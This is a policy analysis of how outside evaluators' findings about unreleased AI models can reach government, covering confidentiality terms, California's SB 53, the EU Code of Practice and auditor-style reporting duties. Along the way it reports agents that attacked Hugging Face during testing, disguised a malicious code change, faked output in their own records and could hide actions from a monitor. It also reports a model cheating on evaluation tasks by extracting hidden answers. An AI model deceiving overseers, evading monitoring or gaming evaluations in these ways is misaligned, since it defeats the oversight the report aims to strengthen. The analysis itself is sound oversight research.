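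There is no reason to doubt that, and it was good of them to disclose it. But emphasis matters to a busy official, who may read only the first page. A report can get every fact right and still leave a reader less worried than an earlier draft would have. Someone who saw only the final version could not judge how large the effect was.

### Records too long for people to read

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). If the average was only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading one transcript at 250 words a minute would take 50 hours. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

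The AI agents that did most of the reading for the investigators ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators had trouble checking because a single message made little sense without much context. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.

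GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used as an analyst, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. Its analyses tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

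The evaluators also made mistakes that they needed more time to correct. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. They thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent, and that this agent had organised much of the work, sending roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the public report might not have described the agents' main coordinator.

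By the end, the records were fairly complete. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The weak point was reading the transcripts, since a government would need more than three people working full-time for a year to read just a tenth of them.

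## What confidentiality terms let evaluators publish or pass on

Evaluators usually can't freely publish what they find inside a company, even when it is important. Before the work starts, they sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that defines some information as confidential and limits what they may do with it. If they break the agreement, the company can end the work and sue.

Companies have a legal reason to insist on NDAs. US law protects information as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a company that showed outsiders its training methods without an NDA could lose that protection.

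An NDA can cover what an evaluator discovers about a model, even if the company didn't already know it. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. Under one of them, confidential information includes unreleased OpenAI models, their outputs, and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them. The assessor needs written approval before any "publication or disclosure", and the terms of the agreement are also confidential.

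Under that excerpt, the rule for non-public models applies if OpenAI has not launched the model by the date the assessor proposes to publish, so it always covers results about a model that OpenAI never launches. Under another excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years for most information, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret.

### Approval, redaction and banned subjects

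An approval right lets the company decide whether a report is published at all. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under such a right. METR said that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could publish without approval the parts that relied only on information that had since become public.

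METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. This is believable because some of the published text is unflattering. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

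Sol's cheating also made METR more dependent on OpenAI. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and it did not trust either figure. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had suggested that Sol could, and had still been private, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion, and METR would have had only an informal understanding to rely on. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

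A redaction right lets the company remove information from a report but not block its publication. Suppose an evaluator writes that an internal model completes 40% of a set of research tasks, up from 15% for the previous model. After redaction, the sentence might mention only a large improvement, without the figures that support it.

How much evaluators can publish or pass on depends on what the company may redact. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as areas where Anthropic can require cuts to METR's reports. An evaluator could describe a jump in capability without mentioning any of these. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI allows redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could include almost any fact about an internal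 model, so the redaction right could work much like an approval right.

A company with even limited redaction rights can remove a lot, as Anthropic did from METR's November report on research speed. That study began two months before Anthropic announced METR's current terms, so it is an imperfect test of those terms.

Some agreements bar evaluators from publishing results on an entire subject. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, except that it may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff will have access to at least one such model.

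This is the most important restriction for a government that wants to know about unreleased capabilities. A ban on a subject hides the findings themselves, whereas a redaction usually hides only the evidence for them. The ban also covers the models that outsiders are least able to check. If Transluce left out a result about a public model, another researcher could run a similar test, but there may be no other researcher with access to an internal model. OpenAI also decides how long a model stays internal. A company with this kind of agreement could keep its most powerful model for its own research and prevent the evaluator from publishing anything about the model's capabilities.

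### Staff conversations and the right to describe what is missing

OpenAI requires that it formally confirm what its employees tell Apollo Research, unless Apollo has independent confirmation. This attestation requirement has some advantages. An engineer may misremember or know only part of a system, and a formal statement commits the company to an answer that people can later check. But OpenAI can decline to confirm something true.

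METR has handled staff conversations differently in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For the 2025 pilot report, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, including its interviews with staff. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) follows the same practice. Readers still have to trust METR about what the employees said, but Anthropic does not have to put each point in a formal statement.

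Meta-transparency is the evaluator's right to tell readers what the company refused or removed, and whether this affected the conclusions. In an early example, METR (2025) reviewed the pilot report and judged that the reasons Anthropic had given publicly justified its redactions on balance, and that the public version marked the redactions accurately. Readers who could not see the missing text at least had the opinion of an outside reviewer who had examined the redactions.

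METR and Redwood Research did not have this right when they tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher and the test ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including an exploit that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

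OpenAI received a 61-page report on these flaws. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the test ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to disclose redactions independently, so an official reading the summary could not tell whether anything important was missing. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

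### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares four arrangements from autumn 2026. The Anthropic terms come from a Reuters report of 15 October. Apollo's terms come from its own statement, which Mowshowitz quotes, and Transluce's come from its pilot announcement.

| Arrangement | OpenAI's or Anthropic's control over publication | What the evaluator may say about missing material |
|---|---|---|
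| METR at Anthropic | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices; narrowly defined redactions | May publicly question redactions without revealing what they hide |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Approval needed to publish | No right to do so is public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; attestation or independent confirmation for staff conversations | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and say when OpenAI declined an attestation |
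| Transluce at OpenAI | Redactions of non-public information; no published results on internal-only models | May report refused access, and say if restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Evaluators in Anthropic's middle tier can publish without approval and publicly challenge redactions. These publication terms resemble METR's, but the tier comes with less access.

The OpenAI terms are less clear about who wins a dispute. Apollo and Transluce both write that OpenAI may "request" redactions, which could mean the evaluator is free to refuse. Transluce would take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than having to persuade the employee who made the redaction, but everyone who would hear the dispute belongs to either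 OpenAI or its foundation.

An evaluator's own policy may not help much either. According to its published principles, SecureBio controls the analysis and writing in its public reports, and developers can't redact results to hide unfavourable findings. SecureBio can therefore refuse to publish a distorted report. But it is in Anthropic's lowest tier, so it needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, even if the review is honest.

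Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has used this power to suppress a finding. SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current report.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Both companies had made broader promises in September. Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that the companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October. Anthropic announced METR's terms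 a week later.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description was not accurate for all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. It said it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models work and established a working relationship.

OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

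Neither company's reply fully answers the Reuters report. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and its lowest tier gives it those rights. OpenAI's reply fits the agreements it signed in November better than its earlier practice. The contract excerpts it published in 2025 required written approval, and the evaluators who tested its monitors that summer could not independently disclose redactions. Reuters relied on unnamed people for its account of the negotiations, but it also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

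The companies argue for restrictions on the grounds that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals. If an AI company tries ten training methods and one works, a rival that learned which one could skip the other nine. An evaluator who moved between the two companies could not forget which method worked. A leak could also be expensive because developers were hoping for trillion-dollar valuations in possible share offerings.

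One measure under discussion was to have company employees observe embedded teams as they worked. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This bar would make leaks less likely, but if it applied to whole organisations, it would also prevent much of the comparison between companies that makes outside evaluators useful. It does not seem to have become a general rule for organisations, because METR reached an agreement with OpenAI a month after Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR.

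The danger of leaks is a good reason to let companies remove technical details, but a weaker reason to let them control conclusions. If an evaluator reports that a model has doubled the pace of research, rivals learn that something worked but not how to copy it. Publishing the conclusion still carries some risk, because rivals may hurry to catch up.

The harder cases involve facts that are both trade secrets and evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that such facts can lead to arguments and redactions. Figures for computing power are one example, because they are relevant to whether AI caused a speed-up.

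More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter that listed independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions for evaluations. These conditions would help evaluators inform the public, but an official who needed computing figures that a company had legitimately kept out of a public report might still not get them.

### Telling an official in confidence

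A company that wants to keep its secrets from competitors could still let an evaluator share them with a government office that agreed to protect them. This would avoid much of the conflict between trade secrets and public evidence. But the evaluator would need permission, and the terms that the companies and evaluators have published do not grant it.

OpenAI's 2025 excerpts contain the most explicit wording. One requires assessors to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and not disclose it to others, with no exception for officials. Another allows disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the assessor must still try to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. Under this clause, an evaluator could probably answer a valid legal demand for documents, but it could not contact CAISI on its own initiative to raise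 a concern.

The terms announced in autumn 2026, as publicly described, do not provide for confidential reports to government. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and Apollo has described two public reports. The accounts of METR's terms at Anthropic cover access, publication and redactions, but mention no confidential reports to government. METR's October proposals to developers included timely publication and openness about access limits and redactions, but Reuters mentions no proposal for a channel to officials.

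Evaluators' own policies are not much clearer about sharing findings with government. SecureBio's principles include consulting people in government, among others, about which biological information is too dangerous to publish, but they don't include a commitment to tell a regulator about an alarming result. Apollo Research aims to limit sensitive information to as few people as practical, which leaves open whether an official could be one of them.

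SecureBio helped write AEF-1, a standard for evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio's principles explain how it meets the standard's main requirements on access, conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, transparency and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio does not mention any right or duty to report to a regulator in this explanation. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so officials could at least learn what restrictions it faced.

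Some agreements may have unpublished clauses that let evaluators share findings with the government. Outsiders might never hear of them, since OpenAI's standard terms make the agreement itself confidential. Officials can't plan around clauses that nobody has announced, so the safest assumption is that an evaluator who has promised not to disclose something isn't allowed to tell the government either. Financial auditors sometimes have a legal duty to report to a regulator, but no AI evaluator's published terms include such a duty.

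Evaluators speak to officials in public. On 30 September 2026, METR published written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate about the Hugging Face attack and other risks from AI agents. The same day, Apollo Research wrote about an appearance by its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who testified about scheming. Both could help senators understand these risks in general. But NDAs still bind witnesses who volunteer to testify, and a public hearing is a poor place to discuss an unreleased model.

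### The immunity in US trade-secret law

US law gives some protection to people who reveal trade secrets to officials. Congress added it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and it is now section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code. An individual is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

- the individual makes it in confidence
- it goes to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer
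- its sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The individual only has to suspect that someone broke the law, not prove it. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and individual contractors. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from someone who did not receive the notice.

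The immunity is from trade-secret claims, so a company might still sue an evaluator for breach of contract, although courts sometimes refuse to enforce agreements that stop people from reporting crimes. It protects individuals, but its effect on their employers is less clear. It also refers to federal, state and local officials, which would include staff at CAISI but not at UK AISI.

The biggest problem for reports about capability is that immunity requires a suspected violation of law. Training a model that doubles the pace of research is not an offence. Anthropic's threshold is company policy, so reaching it does not mean anyone has broken the law. A researcher who told CAISI only that a model had crossed the threshold might give the government very useful information and still have no immunity.

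The company's later behaviour could change this. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so ignoring precautions promised in a framework could violate the law. Misleading investors about the company's research could also be illegal. In either case, an individual could report the suspected violation in confidence and would have a much better claim to immunity. The official might learn about the capability from the report, since it would be part of the background.

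### One finding under four sets of terms

In the earlier example, a company's unreleased March model had doubled the pace of its research by May. An evaluator working inside the company sees the evidence that month and concludes that the model has crossed the company's research threshold. The company has announced nothing and, as far as the evaluator knows, has broken no law.

Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the evaluator could publish its conclusion without the company's consent. The company might remove some of the supporting evidence, and the evaluator could say publicly that it disagreed with the cuts. Officials would learn of the doubling when the report came out, perhaps in July. It is not public whether the evaluator could call them in May. A few weeks of silence would mean little, because a careful report takes time to write, but a much longer silence would be surprising, since the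 company can't veto the conclusion.

In Anthropic's lowest tier, the evaluator could publish only if the company approved, and no publicly available terms would allow the evaluator to tell an official instead. But an official who knew about the review and when to expect the results could still learn something from the evaluator's silence.

Suppose the official initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. She believes that the company would block an alarming report 60% of the time, and a reassuring one 10% of the time for ordinary reasons. These figures are invented. If no report appears, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold becomes

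(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.6.

Her estimate has tripled to 60% because the report is missing. She still has only a suspicion, which an official who had never heard of the review would not have. Governments could therefore benefit from knowing when each evaluation begins and when its report is due, even if they can't see the results.

Under Transluce's terms at OpenAI, the evaluator could publish nothing about the model's results while the model stayed internal. The ban would apply to good and bad results alike, so the official would learn nothing from the evaluator's silence and the estimate would stay at 20%. The evaluator could say that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but the more it explained how, the more it would risk revealing a forbidden result. The board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the full findings and could decide to alert the government,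 but no public term requires it to.

Under Apollo's terms, the source of the information would matter. If an engineer mentioned the doubling in conversation, Apollo would need a formal statement from OpenAI or independent confirmation before reporting it. If OpenAI declined to give the statement, Apollo could report the refusal. A careful official might then ask OpenAI what it had refused to confirm, though OpenAI could have refused because the engineer was wrong.

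If Apollo found the evidence in training records instead, OpenAI could ask it to redact confidential figures but not to remove the finding just because it was unfavourable. Apollo might still not report the finding, because it has agreed to assess four claims about whether models work against their developers, and a model can double the pace of research without working against its developer. An official therefore couldn't conclude anything about research speed from Apollo's reports if they didn't mention it.

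Under the legal exception in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, officials could get the finding with a valid legal demand, but they would need some reason to think it existed. The trade-secret immunity would not help in May, because the evaluator has no violation to report. If the company told investors in June that its research had not sped up, an evaluator's employee who knew otherwise could report the suspected deception to a federal official in confidence.

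## How findings reach government

Existing laws put the duty to report on developers, so most of what evaluators find about internal models reaches government in a document that the company wrote or had a chance to redact. The table lists the routes available in late 2026.

| Route | Who starts it | Does it cover internal models? | Who has a duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | Evaluator, by agreement with the developer | Sometimes; Transluce can't publish such results | Nobody, by law |
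| Report to the company's board | Evaluator, under its contract | Yes, at OpenAI | Evaluator, to the board only |
| Filing under California's SB 53 | Developer | Yes, in summaries of some risk assessments and reports of some incidents | Developer |
| Filing under the EU Code of Practice | Developer | Mainly once the model is due to go on the market | Developer |
| Regulator's request | Official | Yes, if the official has the legal power | Whoever receives the demand |
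| Testimony or briefing | Legislators, officials or the evaluator | Yes, within the limits of any NDA | Nobody, without a subpoena |

### Reports to the public, the board and legislators

Officials can read a public report without any special arrangement, but someone in government has to notice it. They also see it no earlier than the company's rivals do, and only after any redactions. Apollo Research plans two public reports on its work at OpenAI, one about training incentives and the other about evaluations, internal deployment and whether misbehaviour would be detectable. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo promises to list the questions it could not assess, which officials could then put to OpenAI.

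Transluce was due to start its six weeks at OpenAI in early December 2026. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board should therefore receive Transluce's unredacted findings, including those Transluce can't publish, in early 2027. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns, but that power is of little use for a model with no release date.

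Evaluators can also testify or brief officials, as METR's president and Apollo's chief executive did in September. A legislative committee could probably learn more by subpoenaing an evaluator than by hearing from one who volunteers but is bound by an NDA, if its members knew which evaluator to subpoena.

### California's summaries of internal risk

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts every filing duty on the developer. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

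A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. This is the main rule that applies to models before release. The law's public transparency reports are due only when a company makes a model available to others, and lending a model to an evaluator does not count as doing so.

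The words "any assessment" do not distinguish the company's own work from an outsider's. If an evaluator assessed catastrophic risk from an internal model and gave the developer a private report, the developer would arguably have to summarise it for the state, though officials would still be reading the company's version. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose.

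*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a perverse incentive in some reporting rules. If a company has to report only when it has assessed a risk, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the company can reduce what it reports by assessing less.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A doubling in the pace of research is none of these, so the company in the earlier example could know in May that its March model had doubled the pace and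 could probably leave this out of its next summary without breaking the law.

The summaries may not be shared widely either. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law does not apply. SB 53 expressly allows the state to share incident reports and employees' reports with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but that permission does not mention internal-use summaries. An emergency-management agency could therefore hold a worrying summary without the knowledge of CAISI, which has staff who could test the model. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, since these assessments may be the most likely source of information that matters to national security.

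### Which incidents California must hear about

Developers of any size covered by SB 53 must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. The law lists four kinds of incident:

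- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

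The July attack on Hugging Face did not kill or injure anyone, so only the last category could apply. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the attack met every condition. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether its agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The link from the attack to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage was also remote. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same definition.

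KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, while OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

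The outside investigators later found relevant evidence. Some agents had put fake output in their own records, which looks much more like deception than anything public in July. But the 15 days from OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July ended on 5 August, and the investigators made their last visit on 15–16 August, so the company had to judge whether the attack was reportable before the investigators had finished finding out what had happened.

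An evaluator may report an incident directly to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The Cal OES page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal that developers and the public can use. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.

Evaluators also lack a protection that some employees have. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop staff responsible for critical safety risks from warning the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The rule does not cover outside evaluators because they are not employees, even when they are embedded at the company and see the same evidence as its safety researchers.

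### Filings under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The duties here also fall on the developer.

A company that signs the Code of Practice must give a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report is due before the company places the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. It must cover external evaluations as well as the company's own work, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the Code, companies should include evaluators' own reports where these exist, as far as confidentiality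 obligations allow. European officials therefore have a better chance than Californian ones of reading the evaluator's words, but a strict NDA could still keep an evaluator's report from them.

The Code also requires independent external evaluations. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, both in Appendix 3.5. A company is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. The second exemption may be easy to claim while there are so few evaluators.

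These arrangements suit models that are about to be launched better than models a company keeps for its own research. A recital in the AI Act excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act does require a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches a set amount of training computation or the company learns that it will. The notice could reveal that a large model is coming, but it would not include an evaluator's findings.

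For serious incidents, the Code's deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Hugging Face attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day rule could apply without proof of a risk of mass death. It is less clear how the rule applies to the internal model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI never put that model on the market.

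Rival companies may hear about some dangers before any government does. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. How the companies use the agreement in practice is unclear.

### When an official asks

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, seems to have alerted the authorities before OpenAI did. It detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to OpenAI's own testing, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the White House or federal agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated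 with law enforcement and other authorities.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. He sued on 16 November. His complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoena with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times in testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

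The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports Bonta's argument that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", given the flawed environment OpenAI chose for its tests. No court has tested these claims. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Officials can use a subpoena to get information about internal models that no filing rule covers, but only once they know enough to ask for it. Even then, the company's lawyers prepare the answer. A demand to the evaluators might produce more information, such as the fuller private report that the Hugging Face investigators gave OpenAI.

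### Section 10A and the auditor's clock

Financial regulators faced a similar problem, since an auditor may find wrongdoing that its client would prefer to keep quiet. In 1995 Congress added Section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act, which governs companies with publicly traded shares. The version in the U.S. Code works in four steps:

1. If an auditor becomes aware of information indicating that an illegal act has or may have occurred, it must determine whether this is likely and consider the effect on the company's accounts. It must inform management as soon as practicable and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
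2. The auditor must report directly to the full board if it then concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that management and the board have not taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure would justify a non-standard audit report or the auditor's resignation.
3. The company must notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, within one business day of the board's receiving that report, and give the auditor a copy of the notice.
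4. If the auditor does not get the copy in time, it must resign or send its report to the SEC within one more business day. If it resigns, it still has to send the report by the same deadline.

If the board received the report on a Monday, the company would have until the end of Tuesday to notify the SEC. If it didn't, the auditor would have until the end of Wednesday to do so. The earlier steps have no fixed deadline, so weeks could pass before the board receives the report.

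The company gets the first chance to tell the regulator, and the auditor reports only if the company fails to. Private parties can't sue the auditor over what it says in such a report to the SEC, but the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

Companies and auditors rarely get that far. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* (2025), a summary of an SEC notice, puts the number of reports at fewer than ten a year. The threat of a report may make boards fix problems first, which would be a success. Auditors may also avoid reaching conclusions that would trigger the duty to report. We can't tell these explanations apart from the number of reports alone.

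### British auditors and skilled persons

Britain's rules for financial firms have auditors report more directly to the state. The rules grew out of the 1991 collapse of the bank BCCI, after which an official inquiry recommended turning auditors' right to speak to the regulator into a duty. The current rules are in regulations under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. A firm's regulator is the Financial Conduct Authority, the Prudential Regulation Authority or both.

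An auditor must tell the regulator if it reasonably believes a firm has broken, or may have broken, a regulatory requirement in a way that may be of material significance to the regulator. It must also report significant information about whether the firm still meets the conditions for its licence, and any belief that the firm may not survive as a going concern. Unlike a US auditor under Section 10A, it does not have to wait for the board to act.

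Under the Act, an auditor does not breach any duty to the firm by giving the regulator relevant information in good faith, so an ordinary NDA could not prevent the disclosure. An AI evaluator has no such protection for disclosing a finding about a model's capabilities.

British regulators can also start an examination themselves. Under section 166 of the Act, a regulator can require a firm to commission a report from a "skilled person", such as an accountant or technical specialist, or appoint one directly. The regulator defines the subject and, if the firm does the hiring, must nominate or approve the person. The firm pays in either case. The Financial Conduct Authority's rules require a firm that hires a skilled person to let that person share relevant findings with the regulator.

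An AI regulator with the power to commission specialist reports could have a specific concern checked without building a large testing staff. If an official suspected that a company's research had doubled in speed, the regulator could commission a report on that question, and the specialist would have to report the findings to both the regulator and the company.

### A Section 10A for AI evaluators

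*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies choices that designers of any reporting system have to make, including who reports, who receives the report, what counts as an incident and what happens afterwards. An AI version of Section 10A could keep the original's reporting sequence, but it would need a different trigger.

A jump in capability is not illegal, so reporting it to government would need a trigger other than lawbreaking. The trigger could be an evaluator's written conclusion, on reasonable grounds, that an internal model has crossed or may have crossed a threshold in the developer's published safety framework. A second trigger could be that the safeguards promised for that threshold are missing or do not work. Legislators would not have to write technical definitions, but they would need some minimum standard to stop companies from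 raising or blurring their own thresholds.

The words "may have" matter when an evaluator finds a crossing plausible, as METR did with Anthropic's July models. A duty with the British wording would have required a report, but one that applied only if the evaluator thought a crossing "likely" might not have.

A company can avoid a Section 10A report to the SEC by fixing the problem. The same exception would make sense for a missing AI safeguard, but not for a model that crosses a capability threshold, because a government needs to know about a much stronger model even if its developer has responded perfectly.

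The evaluator would first tell the executive responsible for safety and the relevant board committee. It seems fair to give the company five business days to correct mistakes, since people can misread a benchmark score. If the evaluator still held its view, it would report formally to the board, and the two one-day deadlines would then apply. An evaluator that raised the March model with the company on a Monday in May would send its formal report a week later, and the government would know by that Wednesday, nine days after the first warning. Under METR's terms, officials in the earlier example might have waited until July. If lives were in immediate danger, the evaluator should be able to call an official the same day.

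In the United States, CAISI would be the natural recipient because it has staff who can test models, and it can handle classified information. A named officer there should receive the report. Because of concerns about CAISI's ties to the White House, a copy could go to the Commerce Department's inspector general, who could later check whether anyone had acted on it. California's emergency office already has a confidential portal, but Arnold and Llerena expect that states will often lack the expertise and resources for national security questions.

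With its present powers, CAISI could ask to test the model, warn other agencies and look for the same pattern at other companies, but it could not demand records or order a pause. A law that created the duty would therefore need to let officials require documents and commission a second opinion, much as British regulators do with skilled persons. The EU's AI Act comes close to this by letting the Commission demand information about the models it covers, and evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. An evaluator's warning would probably lead to more action in Brussels than in Washington, unless the model was exempt because it was used only internally.

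### False alarms, leaks and closed doors

An evaluator that faces a penalty for silence has a reason to report every doubt. Suppose evaluators at five companies each make 12 judgements a year about whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the true answer is yes in 3 of the 60 cases. If they raise the alarm in 90% of the true cases and 5% of the others, officials should expect

3 × 0.9 + 57 × 0.05 ≈ 5.6

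reports a year, of which about half would be false. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a fairly accurate evaluator could still be wrong in half of its reports because real crossings are rare. A small office could investigate six reports a year. It would be a mistake to make a report trigger an automatic halt, since half of the halts would then be unnecessary. Penalties only for wilful silence, as in Section 10A, would also reduce the pressure to report weak suspicions.

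Leaks are easier to limit. The notice could give the model's codename, the threshold, the evaluator's confidence and a short reason, while the evidence stayed on the company's machines, where officials could inspect it. A statute could exempt the notice from the Freedom of Information Act, as SB 53 exempts its reports from California's public records law. An official might also be tempted to trade on news that a company's research had doubled in speed. The federal ban on insider trading already covers members of Congress and executive-branch staff, and it will matter more if these developers sell shares to the public.

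Companies might show evaluators less if the findings could reach government. A listed company must have an auditor, but an AI developer can limit an evaluator's access or decline to invite one. Lawyers might start sitting in on interviews, and engineers might say less if a casual remark could end up in a government file.

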